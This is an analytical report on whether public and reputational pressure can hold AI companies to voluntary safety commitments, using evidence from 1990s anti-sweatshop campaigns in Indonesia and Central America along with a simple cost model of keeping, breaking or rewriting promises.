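# Can public pressure make AI companies keep their safety promises? Evidence from campaigns over factory labour

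## How public pressure can make a company keep a promise

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have publicly promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and let outsiders check parts of the work. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now cover some of this, but much of it is still voluntary. When the first large batch of safety promises appeared in 2023, Ee and O'Brien, two researchers writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, thought it was unclear how forceful such commitments would be without new legislation (*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*).

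From the 1990s, students and consumer groups campaigned against clothing and footwear brands whose suppliers in Southeast Asia and Latin America paid very low wages. Often the brands had broken no law, or none that local officials enforced, so the campaigners targeted their reputations. Economists later measured what happened to pay and jobs in the factories. If that kind of pressure raised wages where the law was weak, it might also hold AI companies to promises that no court will enforce. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how the pressure worked and whether it could work the same way on an AI company.

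### Promises without a law behind them

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law or contract obliged a company to make. On 29 September 2026, for example, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI). The companies agreed to put controls on their most advanced models, to have an internal team and then an outside auditor check those controls, and to have a board committee oversee the whole process. The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

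A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on testing models for dangerous abilities and on what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) counts eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. The early versions of Anthropic's policy included a pause pledge, a commitment to stop developing and deploying a model if its risks passed a stated threshold before adequate safeguards were ready. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026, and describes the policy as a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic 2026). The nearest equivalent in the factory cases is a code of conduct, a brand's published rules for how its suppliers must treat workers. Like AI companies, brands write the rules that they themselves have to follow.

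### Kinds of pressure

Reputational pressure is the threat that customers, staff, investors or officials will act against a company because of what they learn about its conduct. Public criticism, in a newspaper or a campaigner's report, harms a company mainly through what readers may do next. In a boycott, customers stop buying or say that they will. Staff can refuse work, leak documents or resign. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger of AI to humanity, and within days the heads of several rival companies were saying that development needed to slow down (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). The timing suggests that the resignation influenced them, but doesn't prove it.

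Officials can threaten companies with rules that do not yet exist. The accord refers to future "laws or regulations", a reference that Basu (2026) called vague in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In October the White House's AI task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). As long as officials have no rule to apply, this is still reputational pressure, and companies that comply do so because of what officials might do later.

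A contract gives a particular party the right to insist on a promise. For example, a large institutional buyer, such as a university or government, can make decent factory conditions a term of its purchases from a brand. Campaigners can push companies into such arrangements. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* reports that activism prompted by the 2013 Rana Plaza factory disaster in Bangladesh led to two fire and safety agreements enforced by the brands. A law can be enforced without public outrage. OpenAI faces a class action over a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Duball reports that the plaintiffs rely on a computer-fraud statute. OpenAI would have to answer that suit even if none of its customers had heard of the hack.

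These channels can set each other off, which makes it hard to tell from the historical record which one caused a change. A campaign may embarrass a brand into signing a contract, or push a legislature to act, and any rise in wages that follows has more than one cause. Voluntary commitments can also become law. Williams and Freund count California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that built on company safety frameworks.

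### From a promise to a penalty

Reputational pressure can change what a company does only if several things happen in order. If any of them doesn't happen, the company escapes the pressure.

The promise has to be clear. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to score companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration but found the wording often too vague to score. They had to break eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own, and they advise that any future commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show completion. The September 2026 accord had no dates until December, when the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors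 to ‘monitor model safety’*. In January, anyone who can get an answer from a company can check whether it has an auditor. But the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and the companies promised only to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January, so a company that misses that date has not clearly broken its promise.

Someone outside the company then has to detect the breach. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor the 2023 commitments. On the day the commitments were announced, AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) reported that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Under such an arrangement, outsiders depend a good deal on leaks. In September 2026 the New York Times reported, based on internal company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security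 months before the Hugging Face hack.

For public pressure to work, an audience has to care about the promise and agree that the company has broken it. After Anthropic removed its pause pledge, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but they came to view it more favourably because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not follow in practice. Campaigners will find it hard to organise a sanction when informed people disagree like this.

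The sanction has to harm the company, and how much harm it does depends on the company's size and plans. Basu reports that in September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation above $2 trillion. A few thousand cancelled subscriptions matter little to a firm in that position, though the same number of angry investors might matter a great deal.

The company also has to expect the sanction to be repeated. Safety work is a yearly expense, so managers who think public attention will soon move elsewhere can wait out a scandal that may cost the company money only once.

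### Keep, break or rewrite

A small model shows how these conditions combine. It is the author's illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose that a company has made a promise and now has three courses open to it. It can keep the promise at a cost c, which includes the safety work itself and whatever the company loses by moving more slowly than its rivals. It can break the promise quietly, in which case its expected cost is

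chance of detection × chance of sanction once detected × loss from the sanction.

The company can also rewrite the promise in public, which does it harm R through the criticism and lost trust that follow. It chooses whichever option harms it least. A promise is binding, as the term is used here, when keeping it harms the company less than either breaking it or rewriting it. A line in a blog post may therefore be binding even if a promise that a chief executive signs in front of the president is not.

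Suppose that keeping a promise costs a company 100 in any unit of money (c = 100), and that the company cannot rewrite the promise. If outsiders detect half of all breaches, punish 40 percent of those they detect, and cost the company 300 each time they do, a breach has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.4 × 300 = 60. That is less than 100, so the company breaks the promise. If auditors raise the chance of detection to 0.9 and better-organised customers raise the chance that a detected breach is punished to 0.7, the expected cost rises to 0.9 × 0.7 × 300 = 189, and the company does better to keep its word. But if the company can rewrite the promise for 50, it will do so under either level of scrutiny, because rewriting costs less than keeping the promise or breaking it. If rewriting costs 80, the company breaks the promise quietly under the weaker scrutiny and rewrites it in public under the stronger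 scrutiny, which is still not what campaigners want. The stronger scrutiny makes the company keep its word only if rewriting costs more than 100.

Because the chances multiply, a single low one can keep the expected loss small even when the others are high. If outsiders catch one breach in ten and punish every breach they catch, the company still loses only 30 per breach on average. Each sanction would have to cause a loss of more than 1,000 for the company to keep its promise. A campaign that makes punishment harsher without making breaches easier to see therefore achieves little.

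The model also shows why pressure has to last. In one case, scrutiny is strong, the company can't rewrite its promise, and the safety work costs 100 a year for three years. Keeping the promise costs 300 in total, while breaking it every year costs 567 if the pressure lasts. If the public loses interest after the first year, breaking it costs only 189, so the company is better off breaking the promise and accepting one year of pressure.

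R has no obvious counterpart in ordinary accounts of crime and punishment, where the offender cannot amend the law. A company can change its own safety framework without anyone else's agreement, which it could not do with a contract. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. That count shows how readily a company can revise such a policy, but not whether the policy has become weaker, since a revision can tighten it as well as loosen it.

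Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's choice over the pause pledge in much the same terms. The company could have kept the pledge and paused, which would have meant falling behind other developers. It could have kept the wording and used an escape clause, a footnote that allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. Or it could drop the pledge openly and explain why, which it did. The escape clause does not fit neatly into the model's division, because it amounts to rewriting the pledge in advance. Many readers seem to have missed or discounted the clause, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

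The costs also vary, because c rises in the model when rivals cut corners. An Anthropic executive defended the company's revision by telling TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly argues that safety spending is a cost that rivals can undercut, so when one company weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. R may fall at the same time, since the second company to drop a pledge can point to the first. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use Anthropic's revision as such an excuse.

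The model also leaves out the possibility that a company keeps a conditional promise but avoids ever declaring that the condition has arisen. Williams and Freund report that one justification for the 2026 revision was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Stronger pressure to honour the pledge would have increased that temptation.

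The opposite mistake is to credit pressure when a company would have kept its promise anyway. Some managers believe in the safety work, and some promises describe what the company already planned to do. In both cases c is close to zero. Wang and colleagues want companies to report on their commitments partly so that outsiders can tell whether a company changed its behaviour after making one.

### The argument from the factories

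The case for expecting public pressure to work on AI companies is an argument by analogy. It needs four premises:

1. Campaigns raised labour standards in supplier factories.
2. Reputation did this, and law did not.
3. AI companies face the same pressure.
4. Outsiders can see breaches of AI promises as they can see factory wages.

There is solid evidence that public pressure can raise factory wages. *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) found that campaigns in Indonesia led to large real wage increases at targeted firms, along with some reduction in investment and profits and some plant closures. The finding covers wages in one country, so it leaves open what happened to factory safety, what happened in Latin America, and whether the gains outlasted the campaigns. A stronger claim would be that campaigners created a de facto wage floor, a minimum that firms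 pay because of pressure, whatever the legal minimum is and however weakly officials enforce it.

It is harder to show that concern for reputation caused the improvements, because campaigns and laws tend to arrive together. *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2004) reported that activism and minimum wage legislation together raised real wages for unskilled workers at targeted plants by 50 percent. If laws caused most of the improvement, the lesson for AI is to pass laws, and campaigns matter mainly as a way of getting them passed.

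AI companies care about their reputations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic's filing for its share offering lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to investors. Williams and Freund think that the pause pledge "raised the reputational stakes" of releasing a model without adequate safeguards. But the pressure on AI companies is not necessarily the same as the pressure on brands. A brand that makes its suppliers pay workers more has higher costs, while an AI company that pauses may, in its own view, lose its place at the front of the field. Huamani and Chan note that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and a White House that does not want to lose its edge over China stand in the way. Officials might have put pressure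 on a company that broke a promise to pause, but in 2026 many of them wanted the companies to go faster.

The premise about visibility looks the weakest. Factory workers know what they are paid and can tell a campaigner, who can compare it with the legal minimum. Brands and suppliers also pay for social audits, which check a factory against a code of conduct, though that payment makes the inspectors less reliable. Skipping a safety test leaves no such evidence outside an AI company, and neither does poor protection against theft of a model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model.

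Wang and colleagues gave a company a zero on an indicator when they could not find enough public evidence that it had kept its word. They acknowledge that a company might have done the work and published nothing, in some cases for sound security reasons, so a zero does not necessarily mean a broken promise. Anthropic has since committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, which gives outsiders more to read, but Williams and Freund observe that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Employees can see much more, and so might the auditors that the accord's signatories have promised to hire, if the companies give them real access and let them publish their findings.

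## Indonesia in the 1990s: did campaigns against Nike and its rivals raise wages?

Nike's critics in Indonesia first focused on the wages its suppliers paid, which outsiders could check. In the late 1980s and early 1990s the American labour activist Jeff Ballinger studied workers at plants making Nike shoes, with grants from the US government's aid agency. Harper's magazine published a short article by Ballinger in 1992, CBS broadcast a report featuring him in 1993, and the New York Times, The Economist and Rolling Stone ran articles criticising Nike in 1994. Harrison and Scorse (2005) trace this history in *Improving the Conditions of Workers?* and count the newspaper articles that mention Indonesia together with sweatshops or child labour. The number rose from almost none in 1990 to a peak in 1996. Campaigns and boycotts against Nike, Reebok, Adidas and the clothing chain Gap spread to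 hundreds of college campuses.

Harrison and Scorse write in their 2004 working paper that the campaigns forced Nike and other large footwear firms to raise wages, improve conditions and sign codes of conduct. In *Globalization's Impact on Compliance with Labor Standards* (2003), they list pledges by Nike and Gap to pay substantially more in Asian factories among the best-known successes of the period. By the early 2000s, Nike employed 85 people full-time to monitor labour and environmental standards at its suppliers, and an activist had sued it over its public statements about those standards.

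Pledges don't show what workers were paid, so the two economists used figures that factories had reported to the Indonesian government. They published the results in a working paper in 2004, a shorter article in 2005 and a final version in the *American Economic Review* in 2010. They concluded in all three that campaigns raised wages, but their definition of the targeted plants and some of their numbers vary between versions.

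### The factories and the comparison

Indonesian law requires manufacturers with more than 20 employees to answer an annual survey of over 400 questions. The survey covered about 13,000 firms in 1990 and more than 18,000 in 1999. Harrison and Scorse calculated each plant's average unskilled wage by dividing its total basic pay for production workers by the number of those workers. They focused on 1990 to 1996, because the survey did not ask about exports before 1990 and the financial crisis of 1997 made it almost impossible to separate the effects of labour policy from those of everything else.

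The survey had no question about whether activists were targeting a plant, so the economists had to infer it. In 2004 they counted as targeted every textile, clothing or footwear plant that exported or had foreign owners, and compared these plants with exporters and foreign-owned plants in other industries. In 2005 they narrowed the group to exporting and foreign-owned plants in the districts where suppliers of Nike, Reebok, Adidas and similar brands had attracted media attention, and compared them with similar clothing and footwear plants elsewhere. The 2010 version uses both regions and sectors. None of these definitions identifies the plants whose managers heard from a worried brand. The estimates therefore average plants under heavy pressure with plants under very little, and probably understate the effect on the heavily pressured ones.

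All three versions use difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed, regardless of how far apart they started. The 2005 article gives the averages needed to work through the calculation by hand. The table shows yearly pay per production worker in 1996 US dollars. "Clothing and footwear" includes textiles.

| Type of plant | 1990 | 1996 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting, clothing and footwear | $623 | $886 | $263 (42%) |
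| Exporting, other industries | $824 | $905 | $81 (10%) |
| Foreign-owned, clothing and footwear | $756 | $967 | $211 (28%) |
| Foreign-owned, other industries | $1,517 | $1,618 | $101 (7%) |
| Domestic, clothing and footwear | $459 | $613 | $154 (34%) |
| Domestic, other industries | $483 | $661 | $178 (37%) |

Pay rose by $263 a year at exporting clothing and footwear plants and by $81 at other exporters, a difference in differences of $182. This comparison removes anything that raised pay equally at all exporters, such as general economic growth. The same calculation for foreign-owned plants gives $110, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Domestic clothing and footwear plants, which had no foreign customers for campaigners to pressure, raised pay by slightly less than domestic plants in other industries. This is consistent with the campaigns having caused the extra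 rise at exporters.

The percentage increases are weaker evidence that the campaigns raised wages. Domestic plants, which got hardly any attention from activists, raised pay by more than a third, most likely because Indonesia's legal minimum wage rose. In 1996 dollars, the minimum went from around $400 a year in 1990 to nearly $800 in 1996. The average clothing and footwear exporter paid $623 in 1990 and had to raise wages to meet the 1996 minimum, while the average exporter in other industries already paid $824. Much of the $182 might therefore have come from the higher minimum rather than the campaigns.

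### Separating the campaigns from the minimum wage

To deal with this, Harrison and Scorse's 2004 paper measures how far each plant's 1990 pay fell below the 1996 legal minimum, counting the gap as zero if the plant already paid more. For every 1 percent of gap, plants raised real unskilled pay by about 0.52 percent. The average gap was 50 percent, so Harrison and Scorse attribute a real rise of about 25 percent in unskilled pay across manufacturing to the higher minimum.

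The 2004 paper gives several estimates of the campaigns' effect, measured as the extra wage rise at the targeted plants after accounting for the gap. In the simplest calculation, wages at foreign-owned and exporting clothing and footwear plants grew 9 to 14 percent more than elsewhere over the six years. Adding controls for plant size, capital and workers' education raises the estimate to between 12 and 17 percentage points. With year-by-year data extended back to 1988, the estimate for exporters is 20 to 25 percent. The paper's conclusion gives a range of 10 to 20 percent.

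The paper's combined real wage rise of 50 percent is an upper estimate for exporting plants. About half of it is the 25 percent rise from the legal minimum wage, and the rest is the highest estimate for the campaigns.

The district comparison in the 2005 article matters because a boom in world demand for shoes should lift wages in every shoe-making district, whether activists care about it or not. It found an extra 20 to 25 percent where activists had concentrated their efforts. (On the minimum wage the article is less consistent, crediting it with 25 percent in one place and 35 percent in another.)

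A boom at these plants does not seem to explain the extra rise in pay, because skilled staff should then have gained as well, and in the 2004 data they did not. The extra rise also remained after controlling for productivity, output and spending on technology, and plants did not offset it by cutting benefits. Workers at plants with 25 or fewer employees gained nothing extra, which makes sense if brands bought mainly from large factories.

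### Brands as enforcers of a weak law

Many Indonesian employers ignored the minimum wage. In 1995 the average wage for production workers reached the minimum at fewer than 40 percent of domestic firms, compared with 70 percent of foreign-owned firms. These figures come from a government survey, in which managers might be expected to hide underpayment. Household surveys, where workers had no reason to lie, also suggested that as many as half of workers earned less than the minimum.

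The fine in the mid-1990s was fifty dollars. Harrison and Scorse borrow a model from earlier economists to show what follows. A plant that pays less than the minimum saves money for as long as nobody catches it. If someone does, it has to pay the legal wage and a penalty as well. Underpaying is worthwhile when

(1 − chance of being caught) × saving from underpaying > chance of being caught × penalty.

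A hypothetical factory saves $50,000 a year by underpaying 500 workers by $100 each. If being caught means losing that saving and paying a $50 fine, the factory gains from breaking the law unless inspectors would catch it about 999 times in 1,000. If it would also lose a Nike order worth $200,000 in profit, paying the legal wage is more profitable once the chance of being caught exceeds about one in five. The campaigns could raise both that chance and the resulting loss, because they sent reporters to the factories and gave brands a reason to drop suppliers that embarrassed them.

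The best evidence that this happened is a further test in the 2004 paper. The earlier calculations had assumed that all plants respond to the legal minimum in the same way. When Harrison and Scorse allowed the response to vary, they found that exporting clothing and footwear plants raised wages by 1 percent for every 1 percent gap between their wages and the minimum, while plants on average raised them by 0.5 percent. This difference accounted for all of the exporting plants' extra wage growth, which means the growth came from fuller compliance with the minimum wage.

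Pressure seems to have turned a widely ignored legal minimum into something close to a real wage floor at the targeted exporters. The 2004 results don't show that it created a second floor above the legal one. If the government had left the minimum where it was in 1990, most of these plants would have had to do little to comply, and it's hard to say how much the campaigners could have won.

Nike and its suppliers also could not change Indonesia's minimum wage, so a supplier under pressure had to pay it, defy it or lose business. An AI company under pressure to follow its own safety framework can change the framework instead. The factory result is therefore better evidence that public pressure can make companies obey a weakly enforced AI law than that it can make them keep their own promises.

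### Who made the factories comply?

Pressure for compliance also came through US trade policy. Between 1987 and 1995 American groups filed seven petitions asking the US government to withdraw Indonesia's benefits under the Generalized System of Preferences, which lowers tariffs on goods from poorer countries. The groups complained about limits on the right to organise and strike and about security forces intervening in labour disputes. According to Harrison and Scorse, wages were not among the complaints. The Indonesian government eased some restrictions on unions but mostly responded by raising the minimum wage, which avoided broader reform and helped calm strikers.

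The timing supports a link between the US threats and the minimum wage, whose largest real increases came in 1989 and between 1992 and 1994, when the threats were most serious. The American review gradually ended after President Clinton visited Indonesia in 1994. Between a fifth and a quarter of Indonesia's exports to the United States received the lower tariffs, and if Indonesia had lost them, American companies would also have lost their investment guarantees. Part of the pressure on Indonesian wages therefore came from an official threat backed by law, though American campaigners had asked for it. Harrison and Scorse argue that their estimate of the activists' effect, 10 to 20 percent, is too low if activists also helped raise the minimum wage, because it counts only the extra rise at targeted plants.

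These results could also overstate the campaigns' effect, because the government was encouraging compliance with the new minimum wage too, particularly among exporters. In 2003, Harrison and Scorse found that exporters' compliance had improved during the 1990s, including within the garment industry, and concluded that the government had succeeded in raising it in the exporting sectors that foreigners criticised. A year later, they attributed much the same pattern to activists. Both explanations may be right, but a supplier that started paying the legal wage in 1994 may have feared government inspectors as much as bad publicity.

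The tariff scheme excluded footwear and most textiles and clothing, so an official trying to protect Indonesia's preferences had less reason to put pressure on Nike's suppliers than on other exporters. The campaigns therefore explain the extra wage rise in those industries better than concern over tariffs does, although the government may have worried about the country's image more generally.

Strikes are harder to rule out as an explanation for the wage gains. They multiplied in these years, partly because the government was reluctant to crack down while foreigners were watching, and the strikers' main demand was payment of the legal minimum. The 2004 calculations include no measure of strikes. If workers struck more often at large shoe and clothing factories, the difference-in-differences estimate would overstate the effect of American students' campaigns by including raises that Indonesian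 workers won by striking. Even then, the campaigners could deserve some of the credit, because foreign attention may have protected the strikers.

### Did the higher wages cost jobs?

In 2000 the Academic Consortium on International Trade, a group of economists, circulated a letter warning that meeting some of the campaigners' demands could put poor workers out of work. Scholars Against Sweatshop Labor replied with a letter supporting the activists. Indonesia was the first place where anyone could test the warning with data on thousands of factories.

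The first results favoured the campaigners. Clothing and footwear plants that exported employed an average of 404 production workers in 1990 and 766 in 1996, while the average at other exporting plants fell from 400 to 297. In 2010 Harrison and Scorse again found no significant effect of the campaigns on employment. That paper led the Financial Times columnist Tim Harford to publicly reconsider the subject, according to *MIIS Professor's Article Convinces Financial Times Columnist to Rethink Economics of Sweatshops*, an announcement from Middlebury, where Scorse taught.

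The minimum wage looked much more harmful. In the 2004 and 2005 versions, the doubling of the minimum wage cut unskilled employment by as much as 10 percentage points. *No Sweat?* (Mahmood and Powell, 2024) puts the loss in the 2010 version at 12 to 36 percent, depending on the specification. But Harrison and Scorse also cite work by Vivi Alatas and Lisa Cameron that found no effect on employment at large firms in the industries activists cared about. Alatas and Cameron compared clothing, textile, leather and footwear firms on either side of the border between Jakarta and West Java, where the minimum rose at different rates.

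Harrison and Scorse offer two reasons why a shoe factory might absorb a wage rise that led to job losses elsewhere. Factory labour in developing countries made up only about 4 percent of the cost of a $90 Nike shoe in 1998. Demand was also growing, and Nike's share of the world footwear market rose by almost half during the 1990s. They warn that campaigns may do less well in industries with thin margins and no famous brands.

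The campaigns may still have reduced employment, however. If they raised wages by making plants obey the minimum wage, some of the jobs lost at those plants because of the minimum wage should be attributed to the campaigns. Harrison and Scorse control for the minimum wage and then look for any further job losses at targeted plants, so they could miss losses that the campaigns caused by getting plants to comply with the law.

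Makioka (2021), in *The impact of anti‐sweatshop activism on employment*, re-examined the Indonesian data and found that activism did reduce employment at multinational companies. Makioka argues that the earlier work compared firms that differed in ways it had not accounted for. Makioka instead compared the targeted firms with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of untargeted firms chosen so that its employment follows that of the targeted firms before the campaigns. The estimated effect is any gap that opens afterwards, which Mahmood and Powell report as a 29.8 percent fall in employment. Makioka says the figure includes jobs lost because firms complied more fully with the minimum wage, so the two studies partly measure different things.

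Factories could still have been hiring despite a fall of that kind, because a plant can grow by half and still employ 30 percent fewer people than it otherwise would have. But the fall is large enough to outweigh the wage gains. If wages rose by 20 to 25 percent and employment was 29.8 percent lower, total pay for production workers at these plants would have been 12 to 16 percent lower than without the campaigns. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies whose targeted groups are not identical.

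How people who were not hired fared depends on what other work they could find. The average worker at an exporting clothing or footwear plant earned $886 in 1996, while the average worker at a domestic one earned $613, about 31 percent less. Some people would have found no factory job at all. Mahmood and Powell collected 62 press reports of sweatshop wages from 2011 to 2019 and estimated that average pay exceeded $6.85 a day, adjusted for local prices, in every country they covered except Bangladesh and India. In many of those countries, more than 40 percent of people lived on less than that. The comparison assumes a 60-hour week and leaves out safety and working conditions, which were a major part of the campaigners' complaints.

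Powell (2025) goes further and argues that the anti-sweatshop movement would harm the workers it means to help. For Indonesia, that conclusion holds only if job losses were roughly as large as Makioka estimates. Low local wages alone don't support it, because they also make a pay rise worth more to the workers who keep their jobs. The effect on jobs is still unsettled. Makioka's method deals more directly with the differences between firms, but it is only one re-analysis against the earlier finding, and its result depends on the blended firms remaining a good match after the campaigns began.

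The evidence on closures is mixed too. About 10 percent of plants left the survey each year. In the 2004 paper, large exporters were about 5 percentage points more likely to leave than other large plants, and those in clothing and footwear were a further 4 to 5 points more likely. Only plants with more than about 100 workers had this extra risk, whereas the 2010 version found a higher closure risk at smaller plants. The 2004 paper also found no link between a plant's wage increases and its closure, so the closures may have had another cause. Surviving plants hired enough workers to offset the lost jobs, though workers whose factories shut did not necessarily get the new ones.

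Harrison and Scorse (2010) found lower profits and investment at factories in Indonesia. Nike bought from contractors, so it could protect its reputation while its suppliers bore at least part of the cost. Keeping the promise therefore cost Nike less than the wage figures suggest. An AI company that delays its own model has no supplier to share the loss with.

### What lasted after 1996

The main results stop in 1996, when newspaper interest was still at its height, so they cover what factories did under public scrutiny. In 2003 Harrison and Scorse reported that Nike planned to move many of its Indonesian factories to Vietnam, where average wages were much lower, though Nike said its reason was political stability. In 2005 they warned that the gains might be temporary, as Nike and other foreign firms had begun moving production to China, Vietnam and Cambodia.

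Compliance at foreign-owned firms had recovered by 1999, when more than 80 percent of them paid at least the legal minimum wage. This is weak evidence that the gains survived, because almost 90 percent had complied in 1990, before most of the publicity, and the crisis of 1997 disrupted wages and prices so badly that the 1999 figure cannot be attributed to the campaigns. Newspaper reports collected by Mahmood and Powell still described Nike-linked factories in Indonesia as sweatshops in the 2010s. They gave pay as 50 cents an hour in 2011, $1.42 an hour in 2012 and $3 a day in 2016. These figures vary too much to show whether workers had kept their gains from the 1990s.

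The campaigns probably raised the real wages of unskilled workers at large exporting and foreign-owned plants by 10 to 25 percent over about six years. The legal minimum wage was also rising, which gave activists a figure to enforce, and inspectors and strikers may have produced some of the gain. No one has shown that the gain lasted after the press lost interest.

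## Central America and the Caribbean: pressure on single factories and university buyers

In Indonesia, campaigners had a rising legal minimum wage to enforce, and economists could measure the gains using a survey of thousands of plants. In Central America and the Caribbean, campaigns usually grew out of a dispute at one factory. Most of the evidence about them comes from case histories, many written by participants. This evidence is much clearer on settlements at particular factories than on a de facto wage floor for the region.

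### Gap and the Mandarin factory

Mandarin International, a plant in El Salvador, sewed clothes for Gap and other American retailers. For *Labor Standards Clash With Global Reality*, Kaufman and Gonzalez (2001) interviewed a worker who earned 55 cents an hour there in 1995. She remembered 18-hour days, undrinkable water and bosses who refused bathroom breaks. That year workers went on strike and occupied the plant. In June Mandarin fired more than 350 people, including pregnant women and many union members, according to the news digest *Newsbriefs* (1996).

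The National Labor Committee, a union-backed group in New York, campaigned against the retailers that bought from Mandarin. It sponsored two young garment workers on a two-month speaking tour of the United States and Canada (*The GAP and the Sweatshop Labor in El Salvador*). Around the end of November 1995, hundreds of protesters chanted outside Gap's store in Herald Square, Manhattan (Bauduy, *Campaign Against 'Sweatshop' Products*, 1995).

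J. C. Penney and Dayton Hudson, now called Target, stopped buying from the factory, which put the workers' jobs at risk. Gap planned to leave too, until a group of workers pleaded with it to stay. In December 1995 Gap agreed to let local human rights groups monitor whether the factory followed Gap's code of conduct, and an agreement of 22 March 1996 set out how to repair labour relations at the factory, according to New Tactics in Human Rights' *Independent Monitoring to Verify and Oversee Effective Compliance with Codes of Conduct*. The deal did not make the union safe. Its leaders received death threats on 22 December 1995, as the Salvadoran union federation Central de Trabajadores Democráticos (1996) told the United Nations.

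By 2001 the factory was clean and ventilated, the bathrooms were unlocked, and workers could take complaints to the monitors. The worker who had earned 55 cents an hour now earned 60, a rise of 9 percent over six years before adjusting for inflation.

Gap's code gave the monitors little to enforce on pay. In 1996 the U.S. Department of Labor surveyed large American clothing companies and found that the wage clauses in their codes usually referred to the local legal minimum or the prevailing local wage. El Salvador's government, unlike Indonesia's, was wary of raising its minimum wage because employers might move to Honduras or Nicaragua. A supplier there could therefore comply fully with a typical code and still pay very little.

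Accounts conflict on how many of the fired workers got their jobs back. Kaufman and Gonzalez say the factory took about a year to rehire all of them, though it had recently fired 30 again. IPS's *New Deeal for Maquila Workers* (1997) quotes a Salvadoran organiser as saying that only 70 of roughly 400 had returned almost two years after the deal. New Tactics in Human Rights puts the number at 75 union supporters and several union officials. The lower figures look more reliable because they come from two separate accounts, one of which dates from the time. The organiser said the factory's head blamed the shortfall on lost orders after Gap and another customer, Liz Claiborne, temporarily pulled out. If that was true, the retailers' response to the scandal had removed some of the jobs the campaign was trying to restore.

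Gap paid the monitors $10,000 a year. Kaufman and Gonzalez estimated that repeating the effort at all 4,000 of its contractors' factories would have cost 4.5 percent of Gap's annual profit of $877 million. That is about $40 million, or $10,000 a factory, so the estimate seems to leave out management time, which cost thousands more at this factory alone. A Gap executive doubted that customers would notice or care. Only one of several shoppers the reporters interviewed in the Herald Square store said that reports of sweatshops had ever put her off a brand, though so few interviews are weak evidence about shoppers in general. Gap's managers evidently expected no reward for extending the scheme, and few other American companies copied it.

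Mark Anner, who had served on the monitoring group, thought the industry's low margins and tight deadlines limited what the group could do. "We can only achieve so much in one isolated factory," he said. Later disputes often followed the same pattern. According to California Apparel News' *Gap UNITEs in El Salvador*, Gap placed an order in 2004 with a Salvadoran factory that had reopened with a union after its owners closed it in a labour dispute. After a campaign aimed at Gap and the clothing company Gildan, Partners for Dignity & Rights (2026) reported that 14 women in Haiti had waited nearly two years for wages the law already entitled them to.

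### Russell Athletic and the universities

Russell Athletic, owned by Fruit of the Loom, made sportswear with American universities' names and logos. In 2007 two Fruit of the Loom factories in Honduras fired 145 workers for organising or joining unions. The Worker Rights Consortium, which universities had set up to investigate the factories making their clothing, documented the retaliation. Russell offered the workers their jobs back and paid them $150,000 in lost wages, about $1,000 each.

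A year later Russell was in a much larger dispute. In October 2008, days after talks with the union had reached an impasse, it announced that it would close the unionised Jerzees de Honduras plant, which employed 1,200 people. The consortium concluded that hostility to the union was "a significant factor" in the decision, and its director, Scott Nova, repeated this in an update to universities (Nova, in *Jerzees de Honduras*). The finding is more credible because the consortium had investigated another Russell closure earlier that year and cleared the company of any anti-union motive.

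Russell contested the case for months. The Worker Rights Consortium's *Jerzees Choloma, Jerzees de Honduras, Jerzees Nuevo Dia* lists updates to universities, including replies to Russell's claims that the workers did not want to exercise their right to organise and that death threats had never happened. Meanwhile, the Honduran union and students in North America urged universities to act. The consortium says that more than 100 universities cut their business ties with Russell, while the Maquila Solidarity Network, a Canadian group that took part in the campaign, says that more than 100 told Russell they would withdraw their licences unless it put things right. Some universities may have ended their contracts while others only threatened to. On either account, Russell stood to lose business worth millions of dollars a year.

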